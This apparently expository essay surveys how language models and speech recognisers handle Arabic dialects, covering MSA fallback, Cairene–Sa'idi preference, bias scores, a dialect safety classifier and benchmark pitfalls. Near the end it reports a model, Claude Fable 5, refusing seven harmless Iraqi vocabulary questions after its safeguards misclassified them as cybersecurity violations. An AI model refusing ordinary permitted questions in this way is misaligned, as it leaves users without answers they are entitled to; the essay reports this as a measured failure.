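They tested nine language models on the dialects of Algeria, Egypt, Kuwait, Morocco, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Syria. For one set of prompts, they inserted travel phrases, encyclopaedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics in each dialect into requests that native speakers had translated. A model passed if it replied in the dialect of the prompt. For another set, they asked in English for an answer in a named dialect.

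They scored each reply by multiplying two numbers:

ADI2 = ALDi × P(country)

The score multiplies ALDi, a 0-to-1 measure of how far a sentence departs from MSA, by P(country), the probability that a dialect-identification program gives to the requested country. A reply with an ALDi of 0.8 and a 0.5 probability of being Egyptian scores 0.4. A reply in pure MSA scores 0 because its ALDi is 0. Many sentences are natural in several countries, so even a perfect reply can score below 1. The team therefore also calculated a version that accepts any country in the right region.

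With dialect prompts, almost all the average scores were below 50 per cent. With English requests, only GPT-4o scored above 13 per cent, and only for half of the dialects. Most failures were replies in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) rather than in the wrong dialect. As evidence, the team cites correlations of 0.91 and 0.99 between dialectness and the combined score. These correlations are partly automatic, because dialectness is one of the score's two components, but the team also read replies and found that pure MSA was the default.

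The models seemed to understand dialect better than they wrote it, scoring higher when translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. This comparison is weak evidence, since the automatic score measures overlap with a reference translation and dialect words have many acceptable spellings. The human ratings are more persuasive. Two Egyptians and a Syrian judged the output of GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+ on 50 prompts each. They found it fluent and responsive to the prompts, but mostly not in the right dialect. Their fluency ratings did not fall significantly when the output was more dialectal, so these models could write dialect competently when they did write it.

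All nine models are at least two years old and well behind current ones, so the percentages apply only to that generation. Researchers still study the behaviour as a problem. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (July 2026) reused the dialect-prompt test without the tweets, which the platform X does not allow others to redistribute.

### Why models fall back on MSA

Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training pushes models towards MSA. In this stage, developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and human judgements. Those examples are mostly in MSA or a formal tone. Post-training can apparently have this effect, but it doesn't always. Cohere's raw models kept to the user's dialect better than the post-trained versions did, although human raters scored one raw model higher partly because it repeated the prompt. Meta's Llama 3.1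 was among the best at keeping the dialect both before and after post-training.

Command-R+ also scored higher on every type of text when the team put five example exchanges in dialect before the request. The model had already learned enough dialect to reply in it, so something other than a lack of knowledge was keeping it from doing so without the examples.

Models may reply in MSA because of how they represent dialect internally. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers. If it turned dialect into something close to MSA in its middle layers and worked from that, it would naturally reply in MSA. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this idea in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* They used the MADAR corpus, which has the same travel sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects. They gave two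 multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, 400 sentences per variety, and three other models 100 each.

For each token *x* from one variety, and each competing variety *c*, they calculated a ratio:

Λ(x, c) = p(own variety | x) / p(c | x)

A value below 1 means that the token's internal representation resembles the competitor more than its own variety. If MSA dominated, dialect tokens would repeatedly resemble MSA more than their own variety. In BLOOM and mGPT, about 30 per cent of the comparisons were below 1, at nearly the same rate in every layer, and no single variety was consistently the one that the others resembled. The average share of probability that each variety attracted from the rest was also close to 1/26, or 0.038, which is what an even split among the 26 varieties would give.

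The varieties overlapped heavily, much more than separate languages do, but a simple classifier could still tell them apart better than chance. When the team ran the same test on separate languages, it produced a clear spike in the middle layers, so the method can detect a strong pull.

Sallouh and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The sentences are all travel phrases, a few people wrote each dialect's version, and the models are small by current standards. The findings are still some evidence against the explanation that models reply in MSA because they translate into it internally. The researchers suggest other causes, such as the amount of MSA in the training data, MSA's fixed spelling or the rewards used in post-training, but did not test them.

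According to Sallouh and colleagues, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2025) found that too much overlap between a model's representations of dialect and MSA restricts its ability to write dialect, and that separating them during further training improves the results. This is compatible with the previous study's finding, because overlap with MSA can get in the way of writing dialect even if the model does not pass everything through MSA.

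Harm can therefore arise when a dialect is missing from the post-training data, as well as when it is scarce in the raw training text. A developer could collect a great deal of Egyptian text, post-train the model on formal MSA conversations and still end up with a chatbot that answers Egyptians in MSA.

### When an MSA reply does harm

A serious objection to calling these replies harmful is that Arabic speakers learn to write in MSA, and many expect it from a written source of information. An Egyptian who writes to a ministry in dialect may consider an MSA reply proper. A reply in dialect could even be worse. According to Mohamed Eida and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten varieties of English assess replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models often misused or exaggerated dialect features, which the speakers perceived as mockery.

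*AL-QASIDA* does not show which variety users prefer. Its raters judged whether a reply was in the right dialect, but they were not asked which variety they would have chosen. Robinson and colleagues argue that a formal answer to an informal message sounds unnatural even to people who know MSA well, a plausible claim but not a measured one. Preferences probably also vary by country, as does the habit of writing Arabic in Latin letters.

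The objection is strongest when the user has not asked for dialect and reads MSA easily. A single MSA reply then seems to me to do no representational harm, because it implies nothing about Egyptians and hardly fits Corvi and colleagues' definitions, which concern individual outputs that characterise a group.

The case for replying in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is much weaker when the user has asked for dialect. *AL-QASIDA* prompted models in English to reply in a named dialect, and they still mostly answered in MSA. The case is also weak for people who left school early and struggle with MSA, because they may find the reply hard to use.

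The objection also does not justify treating dialects differently from one another. The requested dialect was one of the better predictors of a model's score, and Robinson and colleagues recommended GPT-4o for English requests only when the user wanted Egyptian or Moroccan. A chatbot that gives everyone MSA ranks the standard above all the dialects, while one that replies in Egyptian when asked but not in Kuwaiti also ranks the dialects against one another, and its users can see the ranking. Researchers have to compare many replies across dialects to find this kind of harm, because no single reply will reveal it.

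### Sa'idi and Cairene

Mohamed Eida and colleagues' 2026 study tests whether language models rank one Egyptian dialect above another. In its first experiment, described earlier, four of the five models strongly preferred Cairene sentences to matched Sa'idi ones, with nonsense versions as a control. The fifth, Llama 3.1, ranked the Cairene version higher only about half the time.

The changes were small. To mark the future tense, for example, Sa'idi puts the letter *ayn* before the verb, Cairene puts an *h*, and the nonsense version put a *d*. The researchers then scored each sentence by its average log probability:

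score = (1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens. Dividing by *n* stops longer sentences from looking less probable merely because they are longer.

Llama's preference for Cairene was weaker partly because it was worse at recognising Egyptian Arabic of any kind. It ranked the nonsense version first 11 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the other models. In four of the five models, the average gap between Cairene and Sa'idi did not differ significantly from the gap between Sa'idi and nonsense, so Sa'idi fell roughly midway between the two.

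Because the original sentences came from a Sa'idi corpus, the researchers say that the models preferred a Cairene form even where it was out of place. That may overstate the case, since the two dialects share many written forms and, with only one feature changed, the rest of a sentence may not have looked particularly Sa'idi.

Cairene forms are more common in writing than Sa'idi ones, so a program that predicts text should rate them as more probable. That rating is not a judgment of either dialect's quality. It matters when a product acts on it, for instance if a phone keyboard "corrects" Sa'idi spellings to Cairene ones.

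#### The effect on exam questions

The second experiment tested whether Sa'idi forms make models answer questions less accurately. The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions from three benchmarks. Those from ArabicMMLU are in MSA, and those from AraDiCE and DialectalArabicMMLU are in Egyptian Arabic. The researchers chose 24 grammatical features, found the questions that contained them and made Cairene, Sa'idi and nonsense versions of each. They changed one feature at a time, then two or more together.

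The table gives the accuracy with Sa'idi forms minus the accuracy with Cairene forms, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and number of features changed | Jais 2 | Llama | NileChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, one | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| ArabicMMLU, two or more | −3.3 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| AraDiCE, one | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| AraDiCE, two or more | −3.9 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| *DialectalArabicMMLU*, one | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
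| *DialectalArabicMMLU*, two or more | −1.5 | −1.4 | −2.7 |

Nearly every figure is negative, and the losses grow when more features change, but most are small. One reason is that little in the test questions is distinctively Sa'idi. In the single-feature test on ArabicMMLU, about 72 per cent of the items changed only the word for "in" or "on", which Sa'idi shortens to a single letter. The team also left out vocabulary. Questions in full Sa'idi might cause larger losses, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

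The models were also weak to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Llama answered about 37 per cent of the AraDiCE questions correctly in Cairene, when guessing would give 29 per cent.

#### How selecting the questions exaggerates the gap

Many questions were too hard for the models in any dialect, so the team also scored each model on only the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene. The losses look large on this measure. NileChat answered 68 per cent of its selected AraDiCE questions correctly when they contained a Sa'idi form, an apparent drop of 32 points from Cairene.

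The method exaggerates the gap because it sets accuracy in Cairene at 100 per cent by definition, so any change of answer can only count against Sa'idi. If a model tends to change its answers whenever the wording changes, the measure counts the answers that become wrong but not those that become right.

The researchers guarded against this by running the test in reverse, starting from the questions that each model had answered correctly in Sa'idi. NileChat now appeared to lose 31 points when the questions switched to Cairene. The published percentages imply roughly these counts, out of 13,400 AraDiCE items with one feature changed:

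| | NileChat | Jais 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both versions | 3,964 | 7,129 |
| Correct only in Cairene | 1,870 | 569 |
| Correct only in Sa'idi | 1,805 | 382 |
| Net advantage for Cairene | 65 (0.5%) | 187 (1.4%) |

NileChat's answers changed between right and wrong on more than a quarter of the items, but almost equally in both directions, so very little of its instability has to do with Sa'idi. Jais 2's answers changed far less often, but the changes favoured Cairene more consistently.

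To check whether such differences could be due to chance, the team used McNemar's test, which ignores the items with the same outcome in both versions. In its simplest form, where *b* is the number correct only in Cairene and *c* the number correct only in Sa'idi, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The counts above give about 1.1 for NileChat and 37 for Jais 2.

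Jais 2 showed the most consistent disadvantage for Sa'idi across all conditions. The disadvantage was significant on ArabicMMLU and AraDiCE, but on *DialectalArabicMMLU* only when three or more features changed. NileChat's disadvantage was significant only on *DialectalArabicMMLU* and disappeared when three or more features changed. Llama's was significant on ArabicMMLU when several features changed and on AraDiCE when one changed, but it disappeared on both when more features changed. Fewer questions contain many of the features, so the effects may have disappeared partly because the samples were smaller.

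NileChat had one of the strongest preferences for Cairene in the first experiment, yet it lost little accuracy overall. A model's preference for the prestigious form is therefore a poor predictor of how many of its users' questions it will answer wrongly.

### Bias scores in Egyptian and MSA

The next step is to connect a system's behaviour to the standing of the people who speak the variety. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025) seems relevant here, as it found higher bias scores in Egyptian Arabic than in MSA.

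The score measures how readily a model associates social groups with abuse. The researchers took sentence templates such as "You are a [adjective] [group] person" and made toxic and non-toxic versions, filling in groups defined by gender, religion, ethnicity, disability, sexual orientation or refugee status. They then calculated:

bias score = pairs in which the toxic version is more probable / all pairs

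To compare two versions, they scored only the words that both share, given the words that differ, so that a version isn't rated higher just because its insult is a common word. A model that rated the toxic version higher half the time would score 0.5.

CamelBERT-DA, a model trained on dialectal Arabic, selected the toxic version in 57.6% of the Egyptian pairs and 34.1% of the MSA pairs. Four other models also selected it more often in Egyptian than in MSA, by between 3.5 and 20 percentage points.

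These results concern what models associate with groups such as refugees or women when the sentence is in Egyptian Arabic. A user who writes in Egyptian Arabic may therefore see more hostile text about those groups than someone who writes in MSA, which would harm the groups and be unpleasant for the user. The results do not show that the models are biased against Egyptians or speakers of Egyptian Arabic.

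Even that comparison is uncertain, because the researchers matched the templates with groups from the corresponding countries. The Egyptian and MSA sets therefore seem to differ in some of the groups named as well as in the variety used. The researchers suggest that Egyptian scores worse because it is scarce in the training data, and that the dialect text in web crawls comes mostly from the Gulf, where internet access is better, but they did not examine the training text. They also assume that Arabic text in web crawls is usually in dialect, whereas Boukhalfa and colleagues' classifier labelled most Arabic web text as MSA.

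The same study measured how often text-generating models completed sentences with words from a list of hurtful terms. Most models again scored somewhat higher in Egyptian than in MSA, though Llama 3.1 scored lower. The Arabic list has 1,147 entries, compared with 3,360 for English, and some of its entries are English words, so it will miss many Arabic insults.

Testing for prejudice against dialect speakers requires a different design. Mohamed Eida and colleagues summarize Bui and colleagues (2025) as finding that language models more often associated German dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic with negative adjectives. An Egyptian version of the test would compare the adjectives a model chooses for the writers of matched Cairene and Sa'idi texts.

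### From behaviour to standing

The way a variety is treated probably affects the people who speak it. Blodgett and colleagues draw on sociolinguistic research showing that beliefs about a variety often turn into beliefs about its speakers. Black Americans have faced such judgments in schools, in housing and in courts, where listeners have misunderstood or disbelieved testimony in African-American English. In Egypt, the stereotype that Sa'idis are ignorant existed long before language models.

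That research shows that the hierarchy exists and does damage, but not that software makes it worse. A chatbot that writes only Cairene may strengthen the idea that Cairene is proper Egyptian, or it may make no difference to people who already hear Cairene in films and on television. Settling the question would require studying people, not just a model's output, for example by measuring their attitudes to Sa'idi before and after months of using a Cairene-only assistant. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) makes the related point that researchers cannot measure these harms directly and have to infer them from what they can observe.

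How much this gap matters depends on how representational harm is defined. If the harm lies in people's psychological states, as Chien and Danks hold, the missing evidence is essential. Corvi and colleagues need less of it, because for them a system entrenches a hierarchy whenever its output reproduces that hierarchy. This makes the link from behaviour to harm almost true by definition. It also means that an output nobody reads could count as harmful, which is hard to accept. Katzman and colleagues hold that the harm is to a group's standing. Their view seems closest to what people mean when they complain that their dialect is missing, but it requires some effect on how society regards the group.

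### Whether lower standing is a wrong in itself

Many researchers avoid this question by pointing to a later material loss. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers they surveyed cited allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest relied on consequences they had not examined, such as a biased model one day sorting job applications. Blodgett and colleagues argue that researchers should treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, because language is one of the ways societies keep some groups below others.

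If a national museum of Egyptian speech had recordings from Cairo, Alexandria and the Delta but none from Upper Egypt, no visitors from Aswan would lose money or a job because of it. They could still reasonably complain that the museum had treated their speech as not worth including.

I think a sceptic would be right to say that the complaint makes sense only because exclusion of this kind usually goes along with worse schools, fewer jobs and open contempt. In a society where Sa'idi speakers had none of those problems, the missing recordings might be just a curatorial mistake. This limits the complaint but doesn't defeat it, because Sa'idi speakers do face those problems and can infer something about their place in society from the museum's omission. A developer therefore cannot answer the charge just by showing that no one lost a resource, although a case with a proven material loss as well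 will be more serious.

### The costs of naming a dialect

Adding a missing dialect to a dataset and labelling it can remedy erasure, but the label can also do harm. Katzman and colleagues point out that adding a group's label helps to avoid erasing the group, while removing the label helps to avoid treating the group's boundaries as fixed, so a developer cannot fully avoid both harms. A "Sa'idi" label would make the dialect visible in a dataset, but it could also suggest that everyone in Upper Egypt speaks the same way, and it would impose an identity on writers who had not chosen it.

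Including a dialect in language technology can also harm its speakers. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) lists both over-exposure and under-exposure as ways that systems treat groups unequally. A program that recognises Sa'idi speech can help a dictation app transcribe it, but it can also help an employer or a police force pick out people from Upper Egypt.

Katzman and colleagues suggest basing the decision on how the system will be used. In their example, a social media platform might remove certain labels to avoid demeaning people, while the makers of a tool that describes photographs to blind users might decide that leaving groups out is worse than sometimes mislabelling them. By the same reasoning, there is a good case for a dictation app to identify a speaker's dialect if it uses the result only to improve the transcript, but a hiring system that screens recorded interviews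 does not need to report which part of Egypt an applicant's accent comes from.

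## Unequal accuracy across dialects and how test sets hide it

When a shortage of dialect data harms people, it is usually because the system makes more mistakes in their dialect than in others. Suppose a bank's automated telephone agent, trained mostly on recordings of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), mishears an Omani caller who wants to block a stolen card. The rest of the system then acts on the wrong request. As Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sada-ASR*, a company's report on its speech recogniser for customer service, the caller cannot see the transcript to correct it.

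A system can work well on a dialect with little data if it has plenty from a closely related one, and a mistake may do no harm if a person catches it. Someone therefore has to measure the accuracy gap, which requires test items in the dialect. Without them, the developer has no score for that dialect, and the system's errors on it do not lower the overall score.

### A safety classifier in six varieties

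In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured such a gap in software that separates harmful requests to a chatbot from harmless ones. Their dataset, published in August 2026, has 24,051 prompts in MSA and five dialects. Four regional teams wrote the prompts over six weeks, first requests that a chatbot should refuse, then ones it should answer.

The prompts cover self-harm, harming others, harassment, bullying, hate speech, fraud and adult content. For example, a Palestinian prompt on how to forge a café invoice is unsafe, while a Syrian one on how a compliment differs from harassment is safe. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their safe-or-unsafe labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement.

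The team trained classifiers on 70 per cent of the prompts, tuned them on 10 per cent and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. MARBERTv2, a language model already trained on about a billion dialectal tweets, performed best.

| Variety | Prompts in the dataset | Test items | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 2,328 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
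| Syrian | 5,190 | 1,030 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 469 | 87% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 438 | 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 348 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 193 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

On the safe-or-unsafe task, accuracy was 0.85 for Moroccan and at least 0.95 for every other variety. With 469 Moroccan test items, chance could move the Moroccan figure by about three points in either direction, much less than the gap of at least ten points. Tagging each prompt with its dialect barely changed MARBERTv2's overall scores.

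### Averaging over dialects

Overall accuracy weights each variety by its share of the test items:

overall accuracy = Σ (items in the variety / all items) × accuracy in the variety

Overall accuracy for the figures in the table is about 96.7 per cent, or 97.8 per cent without the Moroccan prompts. The classifier gets 13 per cent of the Moroccan prompts wrong, almost six times its error rate on the rest. This lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point because Moroccan prompts make up just under a tenth of the test, though they account for around two-fifths of all the errors.

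A developer who never collected Moroccan test items could report the higher figure for the same classifier and look slightly better than a more careful competitor who did collect them. Giving each variety equal weight would still produce an average of 95.8 per cent, so the gap is visible only when each variety's score is reported separately.

Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 harmful prompts, drawn from all the varieties, to seven chatbot models and found that 0.2 to 4.6 per cent of the replies were unsafe. Their table gives one rate per model, so it does not show whether a model replied less safely in Moroccan than in Egyptian. The rates are probably too low, because the AI judge that labelled the replies tended to miss unsafe ones. It agreed with a human annotator on only 77.7 per cent of a sample.

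The dataset contains no Gulf, Iraqi, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian or Libyan prompts, so the classifier's accuracy on those dialects is unknown.

### Scarcity as an explanation

Moroccan scored much lower than Egyptian, Palestinian and Algerian in Zaghouani and colleagues' study, even though their dataset has more prompts in Moroccan than in any of those three. These counts do not support their suggestion that Moroccan scored lower partly because the training data contained less of it. Later in the paper they accept that there was enough Moroccan training data, and suggest instead that Maghrebi Arabic was rare in the pretraining text. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying that text. Algerian is also Maghrebi, and it scored 0.95 with fewer than half as many prompts as Moroccan.

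However, the Algerian test may have been easier. Every safe prompt in the Algerian and Palestinian data is an adult-content question, such as one about religious restrictions after marriage, and neither dialect has any unsafe adult-content prompts. A classifier could get all of these items right by recognising the topic alone. In Moroccan, self-harm, harming others and harassment each include both safe and unsafe prompts, so the topic does not reveal whether a prompt is safe. For example, one safe prompt under harming others asks whether a sister will be upset that the writer cut the clothes she had lent.

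The mix of topics cannot explain the whole gap. About 77 per cent of the Syrian prompts are in categories that contain both safe and unsafe items, compared with 66 per cent of the Moroccan ones, yet the classifier got 97 per cent of the Syrian test right. The Syrian set has twice as many prompts as the Moroccan one, which may have helped. But the classifier's accuracy was 99 per cent on Egyptian, which has slightly fewer prompts than Moroccan, and over half of the Egyptian prompts are adult-content questions, some labelled safe and others unsafe. The rest of the gap could come from Moroccan's distance from the other dialects, or from differences between the teams, if the Moroccan writers produced subtler prompts or drew the line between safe and unsafe differently.

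The Moroccan Macro-F1 of 0.69 for type of harm may be misleadingly low. MARBERTv2 correctly classified 81 per cent of both the Moroccan and the Algerian items, but the Algerian Macro-F1 was 0.80. Moroccan has no adult-content prompts. If the calculation still averaged over seven categories and gave the empty one a zero, the average for the other six would be 0.69 × 7/6, or about 0.80, the same as Algerian. Even at 0.80, Moroccan would be well behind Egyptian, Syrian and MSA.

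### Understanding dialect and producing it

*DialectalArabicMMLU* allows a cleaner comparison because its exam questions are the same in every variety. Nineteen open models with up to 13 billion parameters averaged 51.9 per cent in MSA and 47.7 per cent in the dialects, with dialect scores ranging from 45.0 in Moroccan to 49.8 in Emirati. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The models averaged 62.8 per cent in English, so the gap between English and MSA was more than twice the gap between MSA and the dialects. A larger model, Jais-2-70B, did much better in every variety but still scored 3.5 points lower in the dialects than in MSA.

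These models could often answer a question without being able to name its dialect. They identified the dialect correctly 18.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Telling them the dialect in advance lowered their accuracy on the exam questions by about two points.

Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, tested models' understanding and writing. Their dataset, ArabCulture-Dialogue, has 3,471 short conversations, each in MSA and in the dialect of one of 13 countries. To test understanding, they asked models which of three replies suited the local culture, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

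| Model | Accuracy in MSA | Accuracy in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Jais-2-8B | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% | 60.9% |

The two large commercial models had practically no gap, while the smaller ones in the table lost three to seven points.

The gap looked larger when the models had to write dialect. One task was to translate the conversations. On BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one, GPT-5 scored 43 when translating into MSA and 28 into dialect. Another task was to continue a conversation in a given country's dialect. A language-identification program recognised the requested dialect in only 45 per cent of GPT-5's replies.

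Both measures probably exaggerate the problem. BLEU penalises acceptable dialect spellings that differ from the human translator's, and the identification program allows only one dialect per sentence. The program also labelled only 72 per cent of GPT-5's MSA replies as MSA, which suggests that it makes many mistakes.

Using a language model as the judge introduces a different bias. When GPT-5 rated translations into dialect, it gave its own 4.53 out of 5 and the human translators' 3.86, possibly because it gives higher scores to text in its own style.

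Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, compared automatic scores with human ones. In a manual check of 100 sentences that GPT-4.1-mini translated from English into Egyptian, the model scored about 96 out of 100 for both accuracy and use of the dialect, although its BLEU score was only 23.6. EuroLLM, a smaller model, scored 93 for accuracy but 36 for dialect, so it conveyed the meaning but often in the wrong variety.

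They found another common measure, COMET, unsuitable because it tends to give MSA translations higher scores even when the task calls for dialect. A developer who relied on it could reward a model for producing the wrong variety of Arabic. GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score for Tunisian was only 7.6, but the manual check covered only Egyptian, so it is unclear how much of the low score is due to bad translation and how much to spelling.

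Some models clearly fail to produce dialect. Hala-9B's translations into dialect had an average dialectness score (ALDi) of 0.06, compared with 0.61 for the human versions, so it was writing almost pure MSA. GPT-5's average was also 0.61. Current measures cannot show how large the remaining gap is for models this strong.

### Speech recognition

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of mistakes relative to the length of a human transcript:

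word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the human transcript

Khaled and colleagues ran 12 systems on 120 hours of speech in October 2026. The table gives the error rates of four, as percentages.

| Variety | Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | OpenAI gpt-transcribe | OpenAI Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| Egyptian | 9.5 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 28.1 |
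| Kuwaiti | 14.3 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 31.0 |
| Saudi | 14.7 | 16.9 | 21.2 | 31.1 |
| Qatari | 15.8 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 32.0 |
| Omani | 16.1 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 33.9 |
| Emirati | 18.6 | 20.2 | 26.3 | 37.2 |
| Syrian | 20.2 | 20.0 | 26.9 | 39.6 |
| Lebanese | 25.0 | 23.1 | 30.4 | 45.4 |

The company that makes Sada-ASR also made the test, which is a reason for some caution about the system's lead over its competitors. The pattern across dialects is more reliable because all four systems made the fewest errors in MSA and the most in Lebanese.

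Averaging also hides part of this pattern. Sada-ASR's overall error rate is 11.7 per cent, but MSA makes up 42 per cent of the audio. Weighting each variety equally raises the rate to 15.5 per cent. Khaled and colleagues warn about this and treat the separate figures for each variety as their main result.

The gap between the dialects and MSA has narrowed in absolute terms. Whisper, the oldest of the four systems, has an average error rate of 34.8 per cent across the eight dialects, 20 points above its rate for MSA. Microsoft's system averages 18.2 per cent, 11 points above its rate for MSA. But the ratio has not improved, because transcription of MSA has also become more accurate. Whisper makes 2.4 times as many errors in dialect as in MSA, and Microsoft's system makes 2.6 times as many.

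Scarcity of training data only partly explains the differences in accuracy between dialects. Saudi makes up about a sixth of Sada-ASR's dialect-labelled Arabic training audio, while Omani, Qatari and Lebanese each make up less than 2 per cent. The system does nearly as well in Omani and Qatari as in Saudi, probably because Gulf dialects have much in common, but it does much worse in Lebanese. Some of the Lebanese errors come from writing words in their MSA forms, which a reader might easily understand.

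The test contains no Maghrebi, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, using recordings of speakers of 17 dialects describing pictures. The recordings were new, so no system could have trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest overall error rate, 34.9 per cent. Its error rate was lowest on Iraqi and Ahwazi (the Arabic of Khuzestan in Iran), at 28.3 per cent, and highest on Egyptian, at 49.7 per cent.

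Although Egyptian has far more data, eight of the 12 systems did worst on it, which suggests that these particular Egyptian recordings were difficult. Almieyar has about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, roughly the amount each speaker recorded, so one or two speakers could determine a dialect's score. Regional averages also hide differences in error rate of up to 16.8 points between Maghrebi dialects and 12.8 points between Gulf ones.

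In *Arab Voices*, Iraqi is among the hardest dialects to transcribe instead of the easiest. The lowest error rates among its 14 systems were 10.2 per cent for MSA, 34.8 for Egyptian, 53.7 for Gulf and 71.2 for the main Iraqi dialect. The datasets include telephone calls, which are harder to transcribe than someone describing a picture. Elleuch and colleagues tested each variety on a separate collection of recordings, and the model with the best average had error rates of 18.6 per cent for MSA, 21.5 for Tunisian, 28.4 for Egyptian and 52.9 for Moroccan. Tunisian and Moroccan are both Maghrebi, so the large difference between them may be due as much to the recordings as to the dialects.

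MSA had the lowest error rate in all three studies that included it, but the ranking of the dialects changes from one set of recordings to the next. Showing that systems handle one dialect better than another therefore requires recordings made under similar conditions.

### The strongest models of late 2026

The gap has nearly disappeared for the strongest general-purpose models on multiple-choice questions in dialect. One of the latest studies, by Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) in *Mizan*, seems at first to contradict this. They tested 27 systems in MSA and Iraqi Arabic and reported that most scored 14 to 18 points lower in Iraqi. GPT-6 Astra, tested three days after its release, scored 100 in MSA and 84.4 in Iraqi.

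The two parts do not contain the same tasks, however. Both have questions on language and general knowledge, but the Iraqi part also asks models to extract details from official letters, such as the issuing authority and the action required. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 on the letters. Its average for the other two Iraqi tasks must therefore be:

(3 × 84.4 − 53.7) / 2 = 99.75

The model answered nearly all of the 100 Iraqi multiple-choice questions correctly, so it had almost no dialect gap on those tasks. The letters mainly test knowledge of Iraqi office conventions. The model's weak results on them matter to anyone who wants to use these models in an Iraqi ministry, but without comparable MSA letters they don't show that the model is weak in dialect.

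Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered every MSA question but refused seven Iraqi questions about everyday words such as *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"), because its safety system classified them as cybersecurity violations. None of the other 26 systems refused any questions. Claude Fable 5 got almost all the other Iraqi multiple-choice questions right, so a model can know a dialect and still fail to answer questions about it if its safeguards misclassify ordinary words as dangerous.

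Questions about idiom and culture are still hard for language models. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models 31 prompts about Saudi expressions. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 each scored 53 per cent, Gemini 3.7 scored 51 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 43 per cent. One prompt uses a phrase that means "dash to the shop and come back" but can be misread as an instruction to "blue" the grocery.

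These scores are low partly because the researchers revised or dropped any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial, and deducted points for errors. They also had no MSA version for comparison, so the results show that the models have room to improve in Saudi Arabic, but not that they do worse in it than in MSA.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, 2026) examined Jev, a system that chooses from fixed answers instead of writing text. On matched items in four datasets, its accuracy was between 0.35 and 7.94 points lower in dialect than in MSA. The gap on one dataset, SIB-200, could be due to chance. On banking queries in Palestinian Arabic, Jev lost significantly more accuracy than either of the two language models the researchers compared it with, which a bank could not tell from Jev's average score alone.

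### Translated and synthetic test items

Most of the cleaner comparisons rely on translation, because it keeps the content of the questions the same. But translations tend to stay close to the original wording, which can make the accuracy gap look smaller than it would be in ordinary speech. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, the Saudi version of "Do traits change with age?" is the MSA sentence without its opening question word. Translators were instructed to avoid exaggerating the dialect and to keep MSA terms where these sounded natural, which is sensible for exam questions. As a result, the Saudi and MSA questions share 70 per cent of their combined vocabulary. The figure for Moroccan, which had the lowest scores, is 41 per cent.

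Some translated items are word for word the same as their MSA versions. Elsafty and colleagues ran a separate check without them, because identical questions cannot show a gap in accuracy between a dialect and MSA. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that their translators, who worked from MSA, kept some of its style.

Translation mistakes have the opposite effect, since they make the dialect version harder for reasons unrelated to dialect. In a quality check of *DialectalArabicMMLU*, about 5 per cent of the sampled translations were inaccurate. If each inaccuracy had made the models guess, the average dialect score would have fallen by 0.05 × (51.9 − 25), or about 1.3 points. That is roughly a third of the 4.2-point gap, so mistakes at this rate could not account for all of it.

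Errors in the original questions matter less for the comparison because they lower the score in every variety. They distort a model's overall level more than the gap between its scores. *Jais 3* used three AI judges to check 15 sets of Arabic test items and removed the 5.3 per cent that all three considered flawed. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15 instead of 32.

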